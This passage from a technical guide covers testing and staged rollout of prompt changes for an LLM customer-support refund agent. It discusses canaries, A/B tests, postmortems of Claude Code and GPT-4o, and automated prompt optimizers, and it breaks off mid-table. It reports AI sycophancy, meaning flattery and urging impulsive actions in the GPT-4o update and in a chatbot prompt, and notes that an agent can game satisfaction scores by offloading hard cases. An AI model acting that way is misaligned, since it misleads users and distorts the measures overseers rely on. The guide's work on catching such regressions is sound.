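Meeting the first condition does not prove that the prompt never fails. Twenty payment cases run five times each without a failure give 100 clean runs, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The refund tool therefore still needs its own check in code.

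### What repeated runs buy

Repeated runs help catch rare failures. Song runs each case three to five times and counts it as passed only if every run succeeds, the pass^k measure that Yao and colleagues introduced. A case that succeeds 95% of the time passes five runs in a row only 77% of the time, so the shop might reserve this measure for cases where one failure does real harm.

Adding new cases gives a better estimate of the average score than repeating existing ones. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions once each, and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question lower this to 7.5 points, while the same number of runs spread over 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4.2. Repeats reduce the randomness in the agent's answers, but they can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. But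 someone has to write each new case, while a repeat only requires more model calls.

At the $0.61 per conversation that Yao and colleagues paid, running 777 cases once on both versions costs about $950. Testing each version on an independent sample of cases would cost about $3,600, and running every paired case five times would cost about $4,700. The shop can save nearly half of the $950 by reusing stored results for the deployed version, as long as the model, tools and scorers have not changed.

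Miller advises against lowering the temperature for the test. This would make the results steadier, but it would also change the agent's behavior, so the shop would be testing an agent it doesn't deploy.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Three changes made Anthropic's coding agent worse in the spring of 2026. Anthropic published an account of them on 23 April, after reversing or fixing all three.

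| Shipped | Change | What went wrong | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | Length limits in the system prompt | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

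The first change lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort, and Anthropic judged this a good tradeoff. It added notices telling people they could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

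The second was a change to harness code. It was meant to delete old reasoning once, after a long break, to make a session cheaper to resume. A bug instead made the agent keep losing its record of why it had edited files and called tools. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools, and Anthropic thinks the bug also made them reach their usage limits faster. The bug got through several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When they later ran Anthropic's automated reviewer on the faulty code, it found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 and enough of the surrounding code, but not with Opus 4.6.

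The third was the limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, and shipped it with that model after weeks of tests had shown no regressions. The 3% drop on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 appeared only later, when engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations.

Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* points out that when users think a model has become worse, the cause is often the software around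 it.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continues its line-by-line ablations. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and told its developers to limit model-specific instructions to the model they are meant for. Changes that might make the agent less intelligent also get a soak period (a minimum time at limited exposure) and a gradual rollout. More employees will use the same build as the public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports one user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after the reversal.

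### What a better gate could have caught

Running the broader evaluations before release would probably have caught the problem with the length limits, since they caught it a few days later. It is harder to say how clear the signal was, because Anthropic hasn't published the number of test cases. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, a paired test would need several hundred cases to detect it reliably. Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms. With ten independent evaluations at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one shows a significant change when nothing has changed. The drop appeared with two models, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

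Anthropic blamed the length limits in combination with other prompt changes, and testing combinations takes many runs. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* studied only three kinds of instruction, about format, persona and urgency, and still needed 22,140 runs to cover 27 combinations on 164 problems with five models. Removing one line at a time takes far fewer runs and tests each line together with the rest of the prompt. But if two lines cause the same harm, removing only one of them may change nothing.

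To trigger the idle-session bug, a test would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour, or simulate this, and then continue for several turns on the public build. No number of fresh coding tasks would have triggered it. Someone who knew that the code treated idle sessions differently could have written such a test.

No release gate would have decided how much reasoning effort to use. The tests had already found a small loss of quality, and Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind. Agreeing beforehand on the largest acceptable loss of quality might have forced a discussion, but someone would still have had to choose between speed and intelligence.

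### Too costly or too narrow

Bhardwaj argues against such suites on cost. Detecting a ten-point drop in one scenario takes about 100 runs, so a suite of 50 scenarios takes 5,000. If a run of a complex agent costs $5–15, each check of the suite costs $25,000–75,000. But this assumes a separate verdict for every scenario, and a team that needs only an overall verdict can pool its cases. Costs also vary widely between agents. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 experimental runs cost $227 in total, or about three cents per run.

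Practitioners reduce testing costs mainly by running fewer tests. Before each merge, Song runs only 5–15% of the cases, including all the safety cases and those for the rule that changed, and leaves the full suite for later stages. Song doesn't switch to a cheaper model for these tests, because models differ in how well they follow instructions. Bhardwaj uses sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear, and reports 78% fewer runs. This requires a statistical test designed for repeated checks, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test until it gives the desired answer produces false results. Time seems to be a smaller problem. Maiorano's runs typically took about seven minutes, and each additional case added about six seconds.

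A team can also start with a small test suite. Dingler argues that five examples estimate the same quantity as five thousand, only less accurately, but that a team with no examples hasn't defined what counts as a regression. Song suggests beginning with one important decision and 8–20 situations. A suite of that size can't detect a three-point drop, but it can show that the agent now sends every gift-card refund to a credit card. Building it also requires the team to write down what the agent should do.

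The usual remedy for a narrow test suite is to keep adding cases. Langfuse recommends turning every incident into a permanent test case. Song does too, and forbids dropping a failing case just to get a release through. As a suite gets harder, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones, and Maiorano's completion rate fell as the number of cases grew. Comparing a new version with the deployed one therefore requires running both on the new cases.

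This protects the shop against repeating a mistake, but the mistake may have to affect a customer first. Song concedes that a version can pass every test and still fail in a way nobody wrote down. Langfuse likewise says offline tests cover only the inputs a team thought of, and its next step is giving the new prompt to a small share of real users.

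## Shadow runs, canaries and A/B tests

Once a release candidate has passed its gate, the shop can try it on real traffic in three ways. In a shadow run, the candidate receives copies of real requests, but customers never see its answers and its actions have no effect. In a canary, it serves a small share of customers while the team watches for damage. In an A/B test, it serves a larger, randomly chosen share so the team can compare its performance with the current version's.

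Suppose bundle 42 is live and bundle 43, which has a reworded system prompt, has just passed the gate. The shop handles ten new conversations a minute around the clock, or 14,400 a day.

### Shadow runs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the shadow run after offline tests and simulation, and before the canary. For the refund agent, it could work like this:

1. Bundle 42 answers the customer as usual. For one conversation in ten, the harness also sends the customer's messages to a second process running bundle 43.
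2. When bundle 43 looks up an order, it gets the real record. Any tool that changes something is a stub, a stand-in that records the arguments and returns a plausible result without moving money.
3. The harness stores both versions' messages and tool calls side by side.
4. A program counts the refunds that bundle 43 tried to send to a forbidden payment method, its invalid tool calls, and the conversations in which the two versions acted differently. Reviewers read a sample of the differences.
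5. A single attempt at a forbidden refund sends the candidate back to its author. If there are none in two days and the reviewers accept the differences, the candidate moves on to a canary.

At the $0.38 per conversation that Yao and colleagues paid for their agent, this costs about $550 a day.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, recommends the same combination of real queries and simulated actions. The stubs have to cover everything with an outside effect, including emails, discount codes and notes in the customer's profile. If bundle 43 looks up an order a few seconds after bundle 42 has refunded it, the order will already be closed, so the harness should give bundle 43 the record as bundle 42 first saw it.

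### After the first different action

Copied traffic works well for a program that handles each request independently, but an agent's actions affect what happens next. Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp. Bundle 42 asks for a photo, while bundle 43 goes straight to the refund. The customer then sends a photo, which answers a question that bundle 43 never asked. After that, the two versions are no longer handling the same situation, so comparing them is of little use in judging which is better.

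If the versions choose the same action at each step with probability $a$, they are still in the same situation after $k$ steps with probability $a^k$. After ten steps, that is 60% of conversations with 95% agreement and 35% with 90% agreement. Some of the divergence occurs even without a prompt change, since Yagubyan found that one model's tool calls vary between identical runs. Shadowing bundle 42 with a second copy of itself would show the shop how much divergence to expect when nothing has changed.

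One remedy is to restart the shadow run from the live conversation at every step. The harness gives bundle 43 the conversation so far and records the action it would take next, without executing it. This makes every comparison fair, but bundle 43 is always continuing a conversation that bundle 42 conducted, so the shop never learns whether bundle 43 can recover from its own mistakes.

Another approach is to simulate the customer. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests its support agents on synthetic customers, played by a language model that responds to the agent. The simulator intercepts tool calls and invents results that stay consistent within a conversation, so a record changes only if the agent changes it. Across four versions of one agent, scores from simulated and real conversations were closely correlated. This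 is encouraging, but with only four versions the correlation could be due to chance, and two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator. The method also doesn't test the bank's real back-end systems.

The shop could also let bundle 43 talk to real customers but hold each refund until an employee approves it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests a shadow or approval-gated mode for agents that can modify records, and describes an ordinary traffic split as sufficient for agents that only summarize text. Approval avoids the divergence problem because customers respond to what bundle 43 actually said, but it takes staff time and delays refunds.

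### Canaries

Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, along with an evaluation of whether to continue. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a canary for every change, even those that look safe. Google's engineers were fairly sure that a new caching setting for YouTube was harmless, but releasing it everywhere disabled the service for 13 minutes.

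There is little evidence on how many incidents canaries prevent. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The estimate is the company's own and covers ordinary software, whose failures are easier to notice than an agent's misdirected refund.

For bundle 43, the canary would work as follows:

1. When a customer starts a conversation, the harness turns the customer's ID and the name of the release into a number from 0 to 99. If the canary's share is 5%, customers with numbers 0 to 4 get bundle 43 and everyone else gets bundle 42.
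2. The harness logs the bundle with every model call, and the monitor calculates each signal separately for the two groups.
3. If the canary meets a condition for rollback, the harness gives all new conversations to bundle 42.
4. If the minimum time for the stage passes without a rollback, the program raises the share. Customers who already had bundle 43 keep it, because their numbers stay the same.

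The separate calculation in step 2 is essential. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of its requests but serves only 5% of the traffic, so the error rate for the whole service is 1%, which could be mistaken for noise. Both groups also need to run at the same time. If the shop compared bundle 43 on Monday with bundle 42 on Sunday, the result would partly reflect differences between the two days.

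Each conversation should stay on the version it started with, as with prompts from a registry. Otherwise, Google warns, the canary's response can change the user's next request, which the old version then has to handle. The canary would then affect its own control group.

A customer may also come back about an earlier session, for example complaining on Friday about a refund that went astray on Monday under bundle 43. If the harness assigns each session separately, the complaint might arrive in a session with bundle 42 and count against the wrong version. Assigning by customer avoids this but exposes the same people to a bad version repeatedly. Several sessions from one customer also provide less evidence than the same number from different customers, as with Miller's questions about a single passage.

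A plan for the whole release might look like this:

| Stage | Customers on bundle 43 | Minimum time | Conversations on bundle 43 | Roll back if |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Small canary | 1% | 2 days | About 290 | Any refund goes to a forbidden method, or escalations or failed tool calls rise far above bundle 42's |
| Larger canary | 5% | 2 days | 1,440 | As above, or sampled judge scores clearly fall |
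| A/B test | 50% | 7 days | 50,400 | As above, or the test can't rule out a loss of more than 3 points in cases solved without a person |
| Full release | 100% | None | 14,400 a day | Any refund goes to a forbidden method |

These shares are close to published advice. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests giving a new prompt 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that Nubank starts new agent versions at 1–5%. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, the early stages can be short because they screen for severe failures, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leave finer comparisons to the larger stages.

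### Signals when errors are plausible text

A misstated returns policy doesn't raise the error count, so the team has to look for indirect signs of trouble.

| Signal | What a rise or fall may mean | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations to a person | The agent can't solve the problem, or the customer has lost patience | The number also falls if the agent makes it hard to reach a person |
| Retries | Customers rephrase a request or return about the same order | Repeat visits can take days to appear |
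| Tool failures, or an unusual mix of tool calls | The prompt names an argument wrongly, or the agent issues refunds without looking up the order | A refund to the wrong card is a successful call |
| Sampled judge scores | Answers have become wrong or unclear | The judge makes mistakes and sees only a sample |
| Complaints and survey answers | Customers have noticed a problem | Few people respond, and often late |

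*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends rollback triggers for abnormal patterns of tool calls, spikes in rule violations and alerts about leaked data. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues watch error rates, escalations, the self-service rate (the share of cases the agent resolves without a person) and a satisfaction score. The score is the percentage of customers who would recommend the service after an interaction minus the percentage who would not. An agent can raise this score by passing frustrated customers to a human and keeping the easy cases, so the team needs to look at the score and the self-service rate together.

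Even all these signals together could miss violations of the support manager's refund rule. Customers who paid by gift card and want the refund on a credit card would now get it. They would escalate less, complain less and give better ratings, and every tool call would succeed. When customers would like to break a rule, the monitor has to check the rule directly. The shop would see this problem only if a program compared each refund's destination with the original payment method.

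### What a clean canary proves

If a failure strikes independently with probability $p$ per session, the chance of seeing none in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean canary, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 sessions without a failure, this gives about 1%. The small canary could therefore end without an incident even if bundle 43 fails one customer in a hundred, which would be 144 customers a day after full release.

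Rarer failures usually escape altogether. If a failure strikes one session in 2,000, the chance that a canary of 1,000 sessions contains none is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000}\approx0.61.$$

The same failure would affect about seven customers a day after full release. The shop would need to run the canary for about 6,000 sessions, or more than eight days at 5% of traffic, to have a 95% chance that the failure occurs at least once.

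This assumes that someone notices every failure. If the shop relies on a judge that reads one conversation in ten and catches 70% of the bad ones it reads, it would catch only 7% of failures. The chance that a 1,000-session canary flags a problem that occurs once in 2,000 sessions would then drop from 39% to about 3%. A program can check the destination of every refund at almost no cost, so the shop should monitor payments this way and use the judge only for errors that code can't recognize.

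### Soak periods and rollback thresholds

The shop could reach the numbers above in an afternoon if it gave bundle 43 a large enough share of traffic. A soak period adds a minimum time, because some problems take time to appear. A refund may take days to reach a bank statement, weekend customers ask different questions from weekday customers, and Claude Code's idle-session bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The length of the soak period should therefore depend on the slowest signal the team cares about.

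Long soak periods conflict with frequent releases. The plan above takes eleven days, but the shop edits its prompt three times a week. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping ones contaminate each other's results. The shop could combine several edits in one release, but that would make it harder to tell which edit caused a problem. Its best option is probably to vary the soak by risk, with the full eleven days for anything that affects payments and perhaps two for a change of greeting.

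Some events, such as a forbidden refund, should trigger a rollback the first time they happen. Others, such as escalations, need a threshold that distinguishes damage from random variation. Suppose 10% of conversations normally end in escalation. On its first day, at 1% of traffic, the canary has 144 conversations, of which about 14 would normally escalate. If the shop rolls back at 22 escalations, it will do so by chance in about 3% of canaries and will catch a doubling of the escalation rate about 94% of the time. If it waits until the number of escalations has doubled, it will catch a doubled rate only about half the time. A rise from 10% to 12% would reach the threshold of 22 only about one time in seven, so the shop has to rely on the A/B test to detect a change that small.

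If a team applies a statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm twenty times as the data come in, and stops at the first bad result, the overall risk rises to about 25%. The threshold has to allow for the number of checks.

*Best practices for configuring canary*, from the documentation for the open-source deployment tool Spinnaker, covers canaries that are scored automatically. It suggests starting with a pass score of 95 and a "marginal" threshold of 75, and advises teams to experiment with both. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) likewise treats rollback margins and comparison length as settings to test instead of rules of thumb. The shop could test its thresholds by applying them to the logs of old releases, good and bad, and counting how many bad ones they would have stopped.

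The rollback needs testing too. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends specifying the limits, the data that show a breach, the action to take and the time allowed for it, then checking that the system responds as planned. Walcer and colleagues also advise practicing recovery before an emergency.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* adds that someone must have explicit authority to stop a canary, and it recommends procedures to compensate for actions that a rollback can't undo. If bundle 43 sent refunds to the wrong cards, the shop needs a list of those refunds and a procedure for correcting each one. Conversations still running on bundle 43 are also a risk. When Anthropic updated its research agent, it let tasks in progress continue on the old version, but after a payment failure the shop should hand open conversations to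 employees. An employee or a restarted agent may then repeat a refund that already went through. Gupta and colleagues recommend tools that are safe to call twice, so that the second request changes nothing.

### A/B tests

Canaries and A/B tests usually differ in size and purpose, although Google describes canarying as effectively an A/B test. A canary is used to look for damage, and an A/B test to measure an average effect. Each customer sees only one version, so the shop can't use the paired comparison that greatly reduced the number of test cases needed before release. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% in cases solved without a person again takes about 2,940 conversations per version. With an even split, that is ten hours of traffic, though the shop should still run the test for a whole week to cover different kinds of days. If bundle 43 received only 5% of traffic, the test would need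 about 1,600 conversations on that bundle, slightly more than the larger canary provides.

Nubank has published some of the most detailed results from staged agent releases. Gupta and colleagues tested ten variants of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, each starting at 1% of traffic, after removing unpromising ones with offline evaluations. They also tested four other agents. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

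| Agent | Satisfaction score | Self-service rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 |

Satisfaction and self-service rose together for four of the agents, so those agents can't have gained satisfaction simply by handing more cases to people. Gupta and colleagues attribute the last agent's dip to model requests that temporarily failed. But these results provide little evidence about the effect of prompts alone. The card-delivery baseline could only search help pages and transfer customers to a person, while later versions could track parcels and reissue cards. Better tools probably account for much of the gain.

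Alcobaça and colleagues later tested a change of model. They compared 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and took one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, to a live A/B test. Self-service rose by 8.82 points, the slowest responses became 25% faster, and satisfaction didn't change significantly. Simulation let the bank reject most of the candidates without exposing customers to them.

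The winner of an A/B test usually looks better than it is. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran eight rounds of tests, each about 48 hours long, on the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. An optimizer wrote the candidate prompts, and clinical experts reviewed them before any user saw them. The tests measured the share of users who came back the next day. Seven rounds produced a new prompt, but the improvement was clear by itself in only two of them.

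Multiplying the measured gains gave a total improvement of 29.4%. This is too high because the team chose the candidate with the largest measured gain each time, and such a candidate tends to have had good luck as well as a good prompt. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by moving each estimate toward the average of all candidates:

$$\text{corrected gain}=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y-\mu).$$

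Here $y$ is the measured gain, $\mu$ the average gain, $\tau$ the spread of the true gains, and $s$ the uncertainty of the measurement. Suppose a prompt's measured gain is +6%, the average gain is +1%, the spread of the true gains is 2 points, and the uncertainty is 3 points. The corrected gain is then about +2.5%. For Ash, the correction reduced the total to 13.2%.

Return visits are also a risky target for a chatbot, since people may come back for the flattery. In the fourth round, a prompt that asked for shorter answers did acceptably on return visits, but an automated check found sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in 13.78% of its messages, compared with 2.72% for the current prompt. Zhu and colleagues had decided beforehand that such a prompt could not win, whatever its effect on return visits. OpenAI had no such rule when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025.

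### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, over two days starting on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model's general behavior looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Small A/B tests, which tracked ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk before.

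OpenAI released an update with good scores despite a few testers' misgivings, mainly because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. In hindsight he is right, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so the case doesn't show how much weight such impressions deserve in general. An evaluation for a risk the company already knew about would have been a more dependable safeguard.

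OpenAI monitored the release for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. A full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a 1% canary would have involved millions of them.

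The company has since said it will block a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It is adding sycophancy tests to its release process and plans an optional early-access phase for some updates.

The incident involved a retrained model, so some of it doesn't apply to prompts. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Editing a prompt doesn't change a model's training, and moving an alias back to the previous version takes about a minute rather than a day.

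Other parts of the incident apply directly to prompts. Several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately and may have caused the problem together, as happened with the length limits in Claude Code's prompt. Users' approval was also a poor measure of whether the model was good for them, and a prompt can likewise win approval without being good for users. The shop's customers would probably prefer the manager's refund rule in an A/B test. A longer soak would have exposed fewer people, but it wouldn't have helped much by itself if the team had kept watching the same ratings. OpenAI's emergency remedy was itself a prompt change, which the company released to a very large number of people late on a Sunday night. A team that expects to need such a remedy should write and test it before an incident.

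### A fault in part of the traffic

The sycophantic model reached everyone, whereas Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected only some requests and took weeks to find. All three came from the company's servers rather than from prompts.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Around 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server, so some users got many bad answers and others got none.

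Anthropic normally released changes to small canary groups first and ran benchmarks and safety tests. Its evaluations didn't show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The symptoms differed across platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

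An average success rate is a very poor way to detect this kind of fault. Suppose a misrouted request succeeds 60% of the time and a normal one 80%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall success falls by 0.16 points, and the team would need nearly a million requests from before the change and as many from after it to detect the drop. If 16% are misrouted, overall success falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 requests from each period are enough. But if the team compares the two kinds of server directly, the difference is 20 points, and about 80 requests from each will usually reveal it.

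Comparing versions can also miss a fault that affects both. If bundles 42 and 43 both send some requests to a faulty server, both get worse and the canary shows no difference. The refund agent's logs should therefore record the region and, where the provider reveals it, the server group, so the monitor can compare those too. The shop also needs a fixed minimum standard, because bundle 43 can match bundle 42 while both are failing.

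Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems, where the routing fault had occurred. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The shop can do something similar by sending a few dozen known conversations through the live agent every hour, with the refund tool stubbed. These would use the same servers as customers' requests and could reveal a fault even when the shop hasn't released anything that day.

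## Prompt versions written by automated optimizers

A prompt optimizer can try dozens of wordings for a refund prompt overnight and keep the one that scores best, while a support manager might try three or four in an afternoon. The shop can put the winning prompt through the same gate, canary and A/B test as any other. But the winner's score usually overstates how well it performs, and nobody can explain why the prompt is worded as it is.

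### How the search works

An optimizer needs a starting prompt, some test cases and a metric, which is a program that scores the agent's output on each case. For the refund agent, a search could go like this:

1. The optimizer runs the starting prompt on the cases and scores the results.
2. A language model writes several variants of the prompt.
3. The optimizer scores each variant on the same cases.
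4. It keeps the best ones, discards the rest, and has the model write new variants of the survivors.
5. When it has used up its budget of runs, it returns the prompt with the highest score.

Methods differ mainly in what the writing model sees and in which prompts survive.

APE and OPRO are early methods that rely on scores alone, with no explanation of what went wrong in a particular conversation. In APE, a model looks at examples of inputs and correct outputs and guesses what instruction would produce those outputs, and a program scores the guesses. In OPRO, the model sees earlier prompts with their scores and tries to write one that would score higher.

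DSPy is a programming framework that treats prompt wording somewhat like the output of a compiler. The programmer declares what each step receives and returns. For example, a step might receive an order record and a customer's message and return a refund decision. As Dingler points out, the prompt's wording then becomes a replaceable detail. One of DSPy's optimizers, MIPROv2, searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes how MIPROv2 fits a statistical model to the scores of the combinations tried so far and uses that model to propose promising new ones, which takes far fewer runs than trying them all.

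*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds reflection. It runs a prompt on a few cases, and a language model reads the complete record of each run together with written feedback. For the refund agent, the feedback might be "offered a credit card although the customer paid by gift card", which is more useful than a score of zero. The model then rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on those few cases, GEPA scores it on a larger selection set.

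GEPA also has an unusual rule for choosing which prompt to revise next. It keeps the prompts that do best on at least one case, drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every case, and picks one of the rest at random, favoring those that lead on more cases. A mediocre prompt can still be chosen if it is the only one that handles gift cards well. On four tasks with a small open model, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the optimizer always revised the highest-scoring prompt.

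The written feedback seems to matter a lot. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, ran GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. The agent's score on new topics, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.075 when GEPA received separate feedback on broken links, irrelevant sources and unsupported claims, but fell by 0.021 when it received only one overall score. Each figure is an average of just two searches, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

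Agrawal and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 53.0 across six tasks with the starting prompts, 58.7 with prompts optimized by MIPROv2 and 65.2 with prompts optimized by GEPA. Results with newer models are more mixed. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning Models*, 2026) tested GEPA and SkillOpt, which makes small edits to a skill file. On competition mathematics, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, GEPA didn't help either model and SkillOpt made both perform worse.

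Other recent methods change how the optimizer writes or selects prompts. *ESPO* (2026) chooses its final prompt by repeatedly resampling the test cases, which reduces the influence of a few lucky cases. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts without seeing the validation scores that GEPA relies on.

It is unclear how well an optimized prompt works on another model. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts for Qwen3 8B and found that they also improved GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts that GEPA developed with a DeepSeek model didn't reliably help other models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with hand-written prompts on both benchmarks. A team that changes its model should at least run an optimized prompt through the gate again, and may need to rerun the optimizer.

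### LinkedIn's support agent

The fullest account of an optimizer in a live support system comes from Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*. LinkedIn's agent answers product questions, handles cancellations and routes conversations to human teams. One round of manual prompt work for a single line of business could take weeks, so the company built a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on breeding:

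1. A language model writes a first population of prompts, guided by the company's business rules.
2. The program runs every prompt on a set of test cases and gives it a fitness score, using coded checks and LLM judges.
3. The few highest-scoring prompts, the elite, pass unchanged into the next generation.
4. To fill the remaining places, the program blends the instructions of two elite prompts (crossover) and then alters the result (mutation).
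5. After a fixed number of generations, the program returns the prompt with the highest score.

The business rules are hard constraints, so they don't count toward the score. The program removes any prompt that breaks one, or gives it a fitness of zero. At the shop, the rule that refunds go to the original payment method would be a hard constraint. If it were part of a weighted score, a prompt could break it and still score highest because its apologies were friendlier.

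The search usually runs once a week, but new help content or a detected regression can also trigger it. Each cycle takes hours to days, and the model and the snapshot of help content stay fixed throughout. The winner must then pass offline regression checks and a staged rollout, and the system can return to the previous version if a guardrail fails. Prompts and retrieval settings ship as versioned configuration, without a code release. LinkedIn tries new ways of running the agent in new, low-traffic workflows before using them in established ones.

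LinkedIn compared the complete system with its original agent in a two-week A/B test. It split users evenly and at random between the two, and each user stayed with one version.

| Outcome | Original agent | New system | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Product questions resolved without human help | 33.7% | 42.7% | 9.0 (8.4 to 9.6) |
| Cancellations completed without human help | 61.9% | 66.6% | 4.8 (3.8 to 5.7) |
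| Conversations routed to the right human team | 38.2% | 68.8% | 30.6 (23.6 to 37.6) |

The company had planned to run the test for four weeks but stopped early, using a statistical method that allows repeated checks. Escalations, user ratings, response times and moderation incidents didn't get worse. The intervals for the first two rows are slightly too narrow because they were calculated as if conversations with the same user were independent, but both gains remain clear after a correction.

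These results are good evidence that the new system was better than the old one, but much weaker evidence that the optimizer caused the improvement, because LinkedIn changed three things at once. An evolved prompt replaced the hand-written one, the agent began to decide when to search the help pages, and continuous automated evaluation replaced periodic human checks. Any of these could account for most of the gain. The routing result comes from a fixed, labeled set of 356 decisions, so it is closer to a test score than a measurement of live traffic.

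The separate test of the prompt search used only 30 cases. Over two generations, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 66.7% (20 correct) to 73.3% (22 correct). With either crossover or mutation removed, it stayed at 20 correct. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search needs both, but a difference of two cases is too small to show this.

Their algorithm also stores each prompt's score and never recomputes it. This saves money, but an elite prompt that scored well by luck keeps that score in every later generation. The algorithm then picks the winner on the same cases, and Wang and colleagues describe no held-out set for this search. The later checks may stop a bad winner before it reaches customers, but 73.3% is still a poor estimate of how well the winning prompt works.

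### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose an optimizer writes 20 prompts for the refund agent that are all equally good, and each would handle 65% of conversations correctly in the long run. On 30 test cases, the standard error of one prompt's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{30}}\approx0.087,$$

or about 9 points. Some prompts will score 55% and others 75% by luck, and the optimizer keeps the highest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth, which is about 16 points. The shop would expect its new prompt to handle 81% of conversations, and it would handle 65%.

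This selection bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The table shows the expected excess in points under the same assumptions:

| Equally good candidates | 30 cases | 100 cases | 777 cases |
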